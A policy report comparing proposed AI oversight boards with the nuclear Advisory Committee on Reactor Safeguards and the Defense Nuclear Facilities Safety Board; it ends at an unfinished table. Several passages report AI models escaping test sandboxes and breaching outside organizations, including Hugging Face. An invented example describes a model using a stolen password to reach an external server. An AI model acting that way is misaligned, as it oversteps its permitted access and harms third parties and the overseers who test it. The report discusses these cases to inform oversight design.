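# Proposed AI Oversight Bodies Modeled on Nuclear Advisory Committees

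## What a standing AI safety board is and how to compare one with another

A standing AI safety board is a permanent group of experts with a legal mandate to review the most capable AI models and the companies that train them. "Standing" means it keeps its members, staff and budget between crises, unlike a commission that a government appoints after an accident and dissolves once it has reported. The United States has such bodies for nuclear safety. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) makes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy about nuclear weapons sites. Members of Congress, California officials and several research and advocacy groups have proposed AI bodies that would do some of the same work. The powers of these proposed bodies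 vary so widely that a reader can infer very little about them from the word "board".

### Frontier models and the decision to release one

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, adds that its capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Nobody can measure those capabilities before the model exists, so lawmakers usually go by the computing power used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. Companies planning to train a model above it had to notify the government and share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January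 2025. Computing power is a rough guide to capability, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations.

State laws have since taken up the term. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate frontier models, and that a federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, follows them closely. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the federal draft defines a "large frontier developer" separately, which lets Congress put heavier duties on the biggest companies.

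A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous body of data. Post-training then improves the model's performance in particular areas and adds safety features. The company's own staff may use the model for coding or research, which is called internal deployment, before the company releases it to the public. The company decides whether to release the model, and no federal law requires a risk evaluation first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026, is meant to close this gap.

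Companies set out how they make that decision in safety frameworks, which are published documents listing the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Hastings-Woodhouse calls these capabilities "tripwire capabilities". A typical one would be the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. If testing finds one, the company may have to tell an internal committee or the government, add safeguards, or halt development. The frameworks also set how often to test. In 2025, OpenAI's called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Some tripwires were vague. xAI, for example, had named the benchmarks it would use but not the scores that would trigger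 a response.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report of what its tests found. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing, in 1.5% of test runs where the task could not be solved any other way (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios). SB 53 builds on this practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

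In the second half of 2026 that reliance on companies began to look inadequate, and proposals for outside oversight multiplied. In July OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed later that month that its own models had breached three organizations. By late September the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior, many of them not yet public, Mills's unnamed sources said. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most were not known to have caused harm. Outside researchers and reporters uncovered part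 of this, but the public learned of the first breaches because the companies chose to announce them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organizations complained to the Senate that companies had "not been fully transparent" about such incidents, and asked for mandatory independent evaluations. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects that month's bills in Washington and London to the fear of systems escaping human control. Outside oversight was already under discussion before the breaches. In January, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) was reviewing a ballot initiative on overseeing frontier AI companies.

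### Four kinds of body

An advisory committee gives expert opinions to someone else, who decides. For example, doctors bring a hard case to a hospital ethics committee, which gives its opinion, and the doctors and the family make the choice. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill summary by Sanders and Casar, describes an AI Advisory Board of this kind. Its experts would give scientific and technical advice to a new federal agency, which would hold the powers.

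A board that approves rules has a binding vote on general policy but not on individual cases. A school board, for example, votes on a discipline code drafted by the superintendent's staff, but the principal decides whether to suspend a particular pupil. California's Board of Frontier Models, proposed in a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would largely have been this type of board.

Under a licensing regulator, an activity is forbidden until the regulator permits it. For example, people need a license from the motor vehicle department to drive, and the department can revoke it. The NRC does the same for reactors, with one permission to build and another to operate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration as three models for licensing frontier AI.

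A testing laboratory can test a toaster and report that its casing gives an electric shock, but a retailer or a regulator has to take the toaster off the shelves. Government safety institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, do this kind of testing for AI models. California has added a private version under SB 813, in which independent verification organizations can assess AI systems for safety and risk, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

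Real proposals mix these types. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has sketched an AI Regulatory Commission that would write rules, investigate and fine companies, and possibly license them. Such a body could be "relatively weak" or "extraordinarily powerful" depending on the details (Sunstein 2026, *The AI Regulatory Commission*). Five questions cover most of those details.

### Five questions to ask of any board

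Standing AI safety boards can differ in what they may see, what they may publish, who must answer them, what they may stop, and who can dismiss their members or cut their funding.

An information right is a legal power to access documents, sites, staff or models without the company's consent. Without one, a board can review only what the company chooses to hand over. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that draws on bank regulation, argues that supervisors should have access to any evidence the company's own safety team relies on. It concedes that even a supervisor with dozens of staff cannot read everything and depends on the company to sort the material first.

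Publication power means that a board can publish its findings without permission from the company it reviewed or the official it advises. Security complicates this, because some findings may need to be classified. Sunstein suggests that an AI commission report on risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in one classified and one unclassified version. If the statute doesn't specify who decides what goes into each version, the people under review may end up deciding.

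A duty to respond requires whoever receives the advice to accept or reject it in writing, usually by a deadline. This duty is the DNFSB's main source of influence, since the Energy Department must reply to its recommendations but may reject them. The duty can fall on a company, an agency or a minister, and a proposal that doesn't name one probably creates no duty.

Powers to block vary in timing as well as strength. A licensing requirement blocks an activity until the regulator approves it, while an emergency power has no effect until someone uses it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a regulator that would set binding standards and have emergency authority, with prompt court review. California's November 2026 recommendations include a power to order an immediate shutdown. In the Hugging Face case, the testing involved a model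 that OpenAI had not released, so a board whose authority began at release could not have stopped the testing.

The last question is how long the other four answers will hold. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the ACRS cut back to the minimum its statute requires, and the committee is now carrying that out, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes orders from the same year that let the White House budget office oversee the NRC's rulemaking and made the NRC speed up licensing. A new AI body might start out even weaker. Given recent Supreme Court decisions, Sunstein thinks Congress probably could not protect an AI commission's members from dismissal by the president. A president could publicly promise not to remove them without cause, but no court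 would enforce the promise. Sunstein also raises the possibility of funding the body through a compulsory charge on AI companies. Bank supervisors commonly rely on such fees, which spare them a yearly budget fight as long as the companies cannot bargain over the amount.

### Two boards with one name

Suppose that two invented states, Eastland and Westland, each create a Frontier AI Safety Board with seven expert members.

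| | Eastland | Westland |
|---|---|---|
| What may it see? | Whatever the company has published or volunteers | Any document, test log or model, on demand |
| What may it publish? | Anything, at any time | Nothing without the governor's consent |
| Who must answer it? | The company, in writing, within 30 days | Nobody |
| What may it stop? | Nothing | Any release, for up to 60 days |
| Who controls its members and money? | Fixed terms; a fee set by statute | The governor dismisses at will; the legislature votes the budget each year |

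A company plans to release a model on June 1. In early May, its testers notice that the model used a stolen password to reach an outside server in four of 500 runs. They record this in an internal log, and the company summarizes it in the system card as "rare boundary violations".

Eastland's board first sees the phrase on release day, when the card comes out. It publishes a letter asking what the violations were. The company has until July 1 to reply, a month after the model goes on sale. But the question and the answer are both public, so customers, reporters and legislators can act on them. Westland's board reads the log in the second week of May and orders a 60-day delay, but the public learns only that the model is late. If the governor wants the company to build a new data center in the state, the governor can replace the members and let the release go ahead without anyone having to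 explain why.

A board's powers depend on each other, so counting them is not enough to compare Westland with Eastland. A count would put Westland ahead on seeing and stopping, and Eastland ahead on the rest. But Eastland's freedom to publish is of little use while the company controls what the board knows, and Westland's power to block belongs to the governor.

### What "modeled on" means

In this report, "modeled on" means only that an AI body and a nuclear one do a similar job with similar powers, whether or not anyone copied the nuclear body. To say that the AI body was based on the nuclear one, we also need an author or drafter who names the nuclear body as a pattern. Some do, but they name the NRC far more readily than the two review bodies the report's title refers to.

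The most direct proposal comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who imagines the US government taking over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, and asks what kind of board should oversee the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing its members on the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose members are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. DNFSB members are also legally required to have expertise in nuclear safety. The AI board would have a power the DNFSB lacks, since it could forbid a training run. The DNFSB advises a Secretary who is both "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites, according to the board's *Our Mission and History*, and a government AI project would have the same double role. The DNFSB is a less useful precedent for the boards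 that legislators are drafting, because a private company under a state law would not regulate itself in this way.

Other writers look at particular features of the NRC. Sunstein contrasts the NRC, an independent agency with several members, with the Environmental Protection Agency, an executive agency with a single head, and leans toward the NRC's form for AI. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* starts from the NRC's resident inspectors, who keep offices at power plants, but concludes that bank supervision is the better guide because so much of the work can be done remotely.

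The pattern is similar in the scholarly literature. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those on domestic safety draw on the NRC and aviation regulators, and the review mentions neither the ACRS nor the DNFSB. Much of the rest concerns arms races, treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also uses the IAEA as its comparison. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* takes lessons from nuclear power, but mostly for industry's own associations. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows which practices will not transfer. On that view, someone drafting a proposal for an AI board can learn from the ACRS without claiming that the board is modeled on it.

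Two bills would place AI testing in federal agencies with nuclear responsibilities, which could mislead readers because a program's location doesn't show whether it works like a nuclear review committee. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would put the evaluation of advanced AI in the Energy Department. The American Institute of Physics' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* describes a House bill of July 2026 that would have the National Nuclear Security Administration run an evaluation program.

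The Sanders and Casar summary mentions nuclear weapons only to compare prison terms, but its advisory board would do roughly for an AI agency what the ACRS does for the NRC. By statute, the ACRS advises on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards.

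## How the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews a plant before it is licensed

The ACRS gives the NRC a published opinion on each new commercial power reactor before the NRC decides whether to license it. The committee began as an internal group. Congress wrote it into law in 1957, after the government had kept the committee's advice on one reactor secret.

### The Fermi dispute and the 1957 law

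The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee in 1947, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. In 1950 it added another committee to advise on where to build reactors, which meant studying earthquakes, water and the number of people living nearby. The AEC merged the two in 1953 to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) traces this history through the congressional record. Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC.

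After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate the industry. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. According to *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023), a history by the committee's senior technical adviser, Hossein Nourbakhsh, the site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo, and the design was far more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The ACRS told the AEC in an internal report that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It also doubted that the company could settle the open questions on its own schedule.

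No law required the AEC to publish the report. One of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, described the conclusions to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. The Joint Committee asked for a copy, but the AEC would share it only if Congress kept it confidential, and the Joint Committee declined. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the AEC's chairman had meanwhile told Congress of plans to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not finished its review. In August 1956 the AEC approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. Under the permit, which the AEC labeled "conditional", the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could get an operating license.

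Fermi 1 later had an accident in which a problem with the sodium circulation melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped. The ACRS had complained in 1956 that the data were missing but had not predicted this fault, so the accident is only weak evidence of the committee's foresight.

Congress reacted more to the secrecy than to the engineering. In 1957, the Joint Committee's staff proposed that the law define the ACRS's job and make its reports public. The AEC objected that members would be less candid if the public could read their advice. The staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings for that reason. At hearings that March, a General Electric executive supported publication. Hubert Yount of the insurer Liberty Mutual wanted a strong and impartial committee, but worried that public controversy would discourage people from serving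 on it. Insurers had a stake in the outcome because Congress was also deciding who would pay for a nuclear accident. Congress settled that question in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and put the ACRS provisions in the same law.

### What the Atomic Energy Act requires

Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act creates the committee. The Commission appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. They review safety studies and license applications, advise on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards, and perform any other duties the Commission gives them.

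Section 182b requires the committee to review every license application for a commercial power reactor or a testing facility, and certain other reactor applications if the Commission refers them. The committee's report becomes part of the official record of the application and must be available to the public, except for any classified passages.

In 1962 Congress limited the committee's review of license amendments to those the Commission thinks it should see. The committee's role in license renewals comes from an NRC regulation, which the NRC can change without going back to Congress. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* says the committee must review renewals and significant amendments, which is more than Congress requires.

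Members normally serve no more than three terms, according to the NRC's page on the committee, and their fields range from nuclear engineering and risk assessment to metallurgy and digital control systems. They work part time, for at most 130 days a year, and the NRC paid them an average of about $70,000 each in fiscal 2023. According to a notice inviting candidates in the Federal Register (2026), candidates should have a distinguished record in several areas of nuclear science or engineering, every member needs a security clearance, and the membership must balance different points of view, as the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires.

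The clearance lets members see classified material, and they can discuss a company's trade secrets in closed session. But neither section of the Act gives the committee its own power to demand documents, so it relies on what the applicant files and the NRC staff pass on. This has probably been enough for reactors because applicants need a license and so have good reason to answer questions, whereas an AI company needs no license to release a model. The committee's access to government documents is less secure. Bowen and colleagues warn that White House review of the NRC's rules, ordered in February 2025, may keep drafts from the committee, since the ACRS would normally have to discuss them in public.

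Most meetings are at least partly open, and any member of the public can ask to speak. Across four fiscal years between 2014 and 2023, Bowen and colleagues found that 54.9% of meetings were fully open and 38.4% had an open part followed by a closed session on proprietary information. The other 6.7% were closed.

Neither section provides for dissent, but by custom a member who disagrees can add signed comments to the end of the committee's letter. Arguments over the wording may be recorded less fully. At a meeting on March 5, 2026, the vice chairman, David Petti, read out a draft letter about lessons from recent reviews, and the chairman then dismissed the court reporter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript, which covers 19 minutes, therefore contains the whole draft but none of the discussion that followed.

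### The steps of a review

Before submitting an application, a company planning a new reactor can send the NRC reports on single topics, such as how it will test a new fuel. The ACRS may also review these reports. After the company applies, NRC staff check the application chapter by chapter against the regulations and record their findings in a draft safety evaluation report.

The committee used to wait until the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had done most of their review. Now one member takes the lead and starts alongside the staff, listing the features of the design that deserve attention. A subcommittee meets with the company and the staff. When the staff have a draft with no open questions, the full committee, which meets about ten times a year, questions both the company and the staff and agrees on a letter to the NRC chairman. The letter either supports the staff's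 conclusions or recommends changes.

The staff then publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they think no change is needed. The reply took an average of 1.4 months for the eight projects that have received combined licenses since 2000. If the staff and the committee still disagree, the commissioners decide. The staff finish their safety evaluation, and the Commission votes on the license after an environmental review and a hearing.

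Section 182b requires the committee to report, but no one has to reply, whereas the Secretary of Energy must by law answer the DNFSB. The ACRS relies on NRC practice and on the publicity of its letters. By its own count, the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of the committee's fiscal 2023 recommendations in full and the rest in part. That rate is high for a body that can't compel anyone, but it doesn't show how much each recommendation mattered.

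### The NuScale review

NuScale Power applied in December 2016 for approval of a small reactor whose core was cooled by natural circulation rather than pumps. The ACRS spent 40 meeting days on the design and wrote 27 reports. It identified a few issues that affected several chapters of the staff's evaluation, including the steam generator, the emergency cooling system's valves and boron dilution.

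Boron dissolved in a reactor's cooling water absorbs neutrons, which holds back the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water with very little boron. In some NuScale shutdowns, this diluted water could collect in the downcomer, the channel that carries water back to the bottom of the core. If enough of it flowed into the core, the chain reaction could restart. According to Nuclear News, the committee's review led to changes in the design and in the settings that trigger its safety systems, which reduced this danger.

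In its final letter, dated July 29, 2020, the committee concluded that NuScale could build and operate the reactor without undue risk to the public. It also listed several issues that might still be significant and asked to look at them again. It did so after NuScale applied in 2022 to raise the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts. In a letter of May 21, 2025, the committee found that NuScale had changed the design to deal with boron dilution and had supplied test results for certain valves, and it recommended approval.

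The committee followed one problem through two applications over more than eight years, which a panel appointed for a single review could not easily have done. But the evidence for its influence comes mostly from its own letters and from an adviser on its staff, and doesn't show that the NRC staff would have missed the problem on their own.

### How much time reviews take

Bowen and colleagues measured the time between the staff's finished draft and the committee's letter for every early site permit, combined license and recent construction permit since 2000 that they could find. An early site permit approves a location before the company chooses a design. A combined license covers building and operating a plant.

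| Type of approval | Number | Staff draft to ACRS letter | Share of total licensing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 6 | 2.4 months on average | 5.3% |
| Combined license | 8 | 2.5 months on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permit, Hermes | 1 | 3.1 months | 12.7% |
| Construction permit, Hermes 2 | 1 | 1.4 months | 9.8% |

Reviews took an average of 11.3% of licensing time for Hermes and Hermes 2, two test reactors by the company Kairos Power. This average is the upper end of the range in the study's main finding, that reviews took about 3% to 11% of licensing time.

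The low percentages partly reflect how slow the rest of the licensing process was. A combined license took 85 months on average, so a review of two and a half months was a small part of the total. The Hermes 2 review was much shorter but took up a larger share because the whole process was quicker. If the NRC keeps speeding up its own work, the committee will look like a bigger obstacle even if its reviews take no longer.

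The measure also leaves out work that the committee causes. Staff must prepare for its meetings and answer its questions, and applicants must attend. South Texas, one of the combined licenses, needed 22 subcommittee meetings. The NRC told Bowen and colleagues that it had no figures for the staff hours involved. When the committee asks for a change, the extra work can add months. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it asked the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the river, and the staff asked the applicant for more analysis. Counting that work, the review may have taken up to 24% of the licensing time. But the staff usually needed a few months to finish their report even when the committee had asked for nothing, so the committee did not cause all of the delay.

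The cost of a review is harder to trace because the NRC doesn't record it for individual reviews. Dividing the committee's yearly budget by its number of reports gives $183,000 to $245,000 per report, but that average combines reviews of a whole reactor with reports that needed two meetings. In fiscal 2023 the committee cost $5.4 million, of which 73% paid for its federal staff and 15% for its members. The unrecorded staff time, which the NRC bills to applicants, could cost as much again or more.

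### Whether the committee repeats the staff's work

Congressional staff complained about duplication in 1961. Applicants had to satisfy the AEC and then present the same material to the ACRS, sometimes for minor changes to a license. In 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, similarly called the reviews lengthy, often redundant and of "low safety value".

Emche, Greenwald and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 35 people for *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, including current and former members of the committee, former commissioners and former NRC staff. Nearly all thought the committee could be valuable, and all thought it needed to modernize. Most wanted shorter reviews limited to safety. Some of the report's recommendations suggest that meetings could be unpleasant. It proposes that members explain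 the safety concern behind a question, that no one member dominate a subject, and that the committee stop badgering staff who cannot answer on the spot.

Defenders reply that the staff check whether an application meets the regulations, whereas the committee considers how the whole plant would behave and what the regulations might have left out. The committee's broader review was most useful when the regulations were new. In 1959 the committee would not accept the Piqua reactor in Ohio, which used an unusual organic coolant, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. Its 1964 report on the Connecticut Yankee plant was the first to call for a study of accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core, and designers of large reactors changed their plans as a result. The committee also pressed the issue of emergency planning in 1966, which eventually led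 to minimum federal requirements.

The committee expects to be useful in the same way again, because many new designs use sodium, helium or molten salt instead of water. In a draft letter of March 2026, it points out that much NRC guidance concerns the behavior of boiling water in large reactors, while the main worry in a sodium reactor may be fire. It also criticizes some applicants for changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough technical justification, which it thinks could make an accident more likely.

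The committee's reviews have been more useful for some types of application than for others. It recommended no action on five of the six early site permits. It also made no recommendations on the combined licenses for North Anna 3 and William States Lee, which used designs it had seen in earlier applications. These reviews added little beyond reassurance. By contrast, the committee's findings at NuScale and Piqua concerned unfamiliar designs.

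The duplication was also partly the committee's choice. In the first NuScale review, it went through the application chapter by chapter, much as the staff had. It has since reviewed the overall case for a plant's safety instead, and has held far fewer meetings. Halnon, in *Advancing Reactor Safety Reviews for the Future*, counts 19 meeting days for Hermes and four for Hermes 2. The committee needed six for TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits the committee's engagement, parallel reviews and better management with cutting up to eight months from the schedule for construction permits.

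Most reformers now agree that the committee should be able to skip routine cases, but they disagree about who should choose which cases it reviews. In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let the commissioners decide. A year later the new NRC proposed leaving the choice to the committee, whose members unanimously supported the idea. Congress passed neither proposal. Emche and colleagues want Congress to end the compulsory reviews and want the Commission to direct the committee toward new and significant issues. Bowen and colleagues want the committee to choose. They argue that the commissioners have less technical knowledge than the committee and would rely on their staff for advice, and that the staff might prefer that nobody examine their work. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, made much the same argument to Congress in 1962.

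### Executive Order 14300 and the statutory minimum

On May 23, 2025, two days after the second NuScale letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which cut the committee back to its statutory minimum and limited the focus of its licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. The order does not specify who decides what is novel. So far the committee has done much of the screening itself, using a checklist to decide what to review.

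In practice, the statutory minimum meant reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. Before the order, the committee had also reported on the NRC's research program, its regulatory guides and the renewal of old licenses. Renewal reviews were the easiest to drop because only a regulation required them. The committee had reviewed all 89 renewals the staff had approved by July 2025. That summer the NRC exempted the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois from its own rule, citing the executive order. Bowen and colleagues consider these exemptions bad regulatory practice, although they agree that most renewals no longer need the committee's review.

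The Commission can still send the committee other work. It asked for a review of the plan to restart Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan. The committee discussed cracks in the steam generator tubes at a public meeting in September 2025, and residents called in with their concerns. The committee found the plan sound, advised the staff on how to handle the cracking and said it would keep watching the plant after the restart.

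Membership has fallen, though the decline began before the order. The committee had 14 members in 2014 and 2017, ten in 2020, 12 in 2023 and nine by April 2026. In a memo to the commissioners, *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member*, the committee's executive director warned that three terms would end in mid-2027 (Bailey, 2026). One of the three, the committee's only member whose main expertise is in advanced reactor fuels, does not want another term, and finding a replacement can take a year.

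The committee's remaining workload is growing. Bailey described a steady and increasing flow of new reactor projects, with fixed timelines for review. According to an NRC summary of the meeting, the committee worked on urgent applications during the government shutdown and finished its letter on Natrium on November 16, 2025. On October 16, 2026, it reported on Long Mott, a plant in Texas with four gas-cooled reactors. NRC staff completed the *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) of the plant the same month.

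The order may also have changed how the committee sees its role. Halnon, who became chairman in 2026, describes the response to the order as a "One-Team" effort by the whole agency, and the March draft letter lists advancing the administration's goal of safe nuclear deployment among its themes. This is odd language for a committee whose job is to check the agency's work. But the same letter also criticizes applicants, which suggests that members still raise safety problems.

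The NRC is now writing the committee's narrower role into its regulations. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed a rule titled "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". In November, the agency announced a rule focusing the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including new technologies and first-of-a-kind designs. Halnon supports the change in the announcement, which Newsroom America published as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, which would be late January 2027 at the earliest.

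Congress could remove the reviews that section 182b requires, but a regulation cannot. The *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from Representative Harshbarger, would have the committee review an application only if the Commission specifically asked. Members could propose a review but not begin one without that request. The Commission would also pick the chair, whom the members now elect, and members would normally serve at most two terms. Reports on the remaining reviews would stay public. In July, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Democrats objected to the limits on independent review.

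The draft would have a larger effect alongside the executive order than alone, because the statutory minimum would no longer include reviewing any license application. The commissioners could then end the committee's reviews of new reactors by not asking for any.

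## How the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board obliges the Energy Department to answer

The law requires the Secretary of Energy to answer recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) on a fixed timetable. Congress also gave the board a strong right to information so that its recommendations would be well informed. Both arrangements depend on the Energy Department's cooperation, much of which stopped in 2026.

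### Why Congress created a board that can only advise

The Energy Department owns the sites where contractors build and dismantle nuclear weapons, manages the resulting waste, and regulates safety at those sites itself. During the Cold War it put production ahead of safety, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened at commercial reactors, but they made lawmakers doubt that the department could police its own sites. In 1988 Congress set up the board as a separate agency.

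The board has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. About 110 staff help them oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites.

The board cannot write regulations or fine anyone, and the statute suggests why. The board's mission is to inform the Secretary of Energy, who both operates and regulates the facilities, so one official remains responsible for safety. The Secretary can also set aside a recommendation that would interfere with meeting the yearly requirements for the weapons stockpile. A board that could close a plant could have halted weapons production on its own, which Congress probably did not want. Congress tried to make the board's advice hard to ignore by requiring the Secretary to answer it in public.

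### The calendar of a recommendation

Section 2286d of the U.S. Code's *Title 42* sets the timetable.

| Step | Deadline | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| The board sends the Secretary a draft, with its findings and data | At least 30 days before the final version | None needed |
| The Secretary may comment on the draft | 30 days after receiving it | As long as the board allows |
| The board publishes the final recommendation and the related letters | "Promptly"; the public then has 30 days to comment | None |
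| The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part | 45 days after publication | Up to 45 days, if the board agrees |
| After a rejection, the board reaffirms or revises its recommendation | No deadline | None needed |
| The Secretary makes a final decision and sends the reasons to Congress | 30 days after hearing from the board | None |
| The Secretary sends the board an implementation plan | 90 days after publishing the final decision | 45 days, with notice to the board and Congress |
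| The Secretary completes the plan | One year after sending it | No limit, but the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress |

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation at once and nobody asks for more time, the department should finish the work about a year and a half after the draft. The public can comment on the Secretary's response, and the board can hold hearings on it.

The draft stage dates from 2013. Before then, the board could send the Secretary a final recommendation without showing anyone a draft.

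The Secretary can avoid carrying out a recommendation in several ways. One is to reject it twice, which ends the matter as long as six congressional committees receive the reasons. Another is to accept it and later find that carrying it out is impracticable for budget reasons or would affect the stockpile. The Secretary must then report this finding to the president and the same committees. Section 2286d sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

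If a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the board sends it to the president as well as the Secretary, and the president decides whether to accept it. The board must still publish the recommendation, except for any classified parts.

### Recommendation 2020-1

Recommendation 2020-1 grew out of a dispute over the department's main nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830. The rule requires the contractor at each facility to write a "safety basis", which analyzes what could go wrong and lists the controls that should prevent it. The contractor updates this analysis every year for the department's approval. In August 2018 the department proposed to stop requiring that it approve these updates. It also proposed to remove the rule's definitions of hazard categories, which determine which safety requirements apply to a facility. The board objected in public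 comments that October and drafted a formal recommendation a year later.

The department received the draft on October 16, 2019. On November 13, two days before comments were due, it asked for 60 more days. The board granted 30, until December 16, and the department's comments are dated December 17. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) reprints this correspondence.

In its comments, the department denied that the changes would weaken safety and argued that its orders and guides already covered much of what the board wanted. It would not discuss the points that overlapped with the pending rule because the board was going to publish the correspondence, and it offered a private briefing on the rule instead. As a result, the public did not see some of the department's reasoning about the changes that had started the dispute.

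The department also objected to item 5.c of the draft, which it thought would disrupt the work of its internal inspection office. The final recommendation has four parts and no item 5.c, so the comments may well have influenced the text.

The board published the final version on March 13, 2020. It asked the department to create a formal process for upgrading aging facilities, where deferred maintenance had grown by 25% in four years to $5.9 billion. It also asked the department to keep the hazard categories in the rule, find out why the yearly updates were going badly before dropping any requirements, and turn some of its optional guidance into binding rules.

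The Secretary's answer was due by April 27, or by June 11 with the longest extension. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a set of Energy Department slides, gives 2021 as the year the Secretary accepted the recommendation. Either the Secretary had first rejected at least part of it, which would have led to a second round, or the answer was late.

The implementation plan had 17 milestones. In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) counts 11 as complete by the end of September 2024, including everything it had promised on aging facilities. It then told the board that three others would be late. Some of the remaining work requires new standards and directives, and the department had paused all development of these to deal with executive orders. In July 2026 the board told Congress that it had heard nothing about the outstanding items.

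The next month, the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four more under an initiative called Project Velocity. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asks the department's acting inspector general to find out whether the changes weakened safety. The department was rewriting its directives again even though, after more than six years, it had not finished acting on a recommendation to strengthen its safety rules.

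### How often the Secretary accepts and how long the work takes

GAO's account, the department's annual report and the board's letters cover the fate of four recommendations made since 2019.

| Recommendation | Subject | Secretary's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
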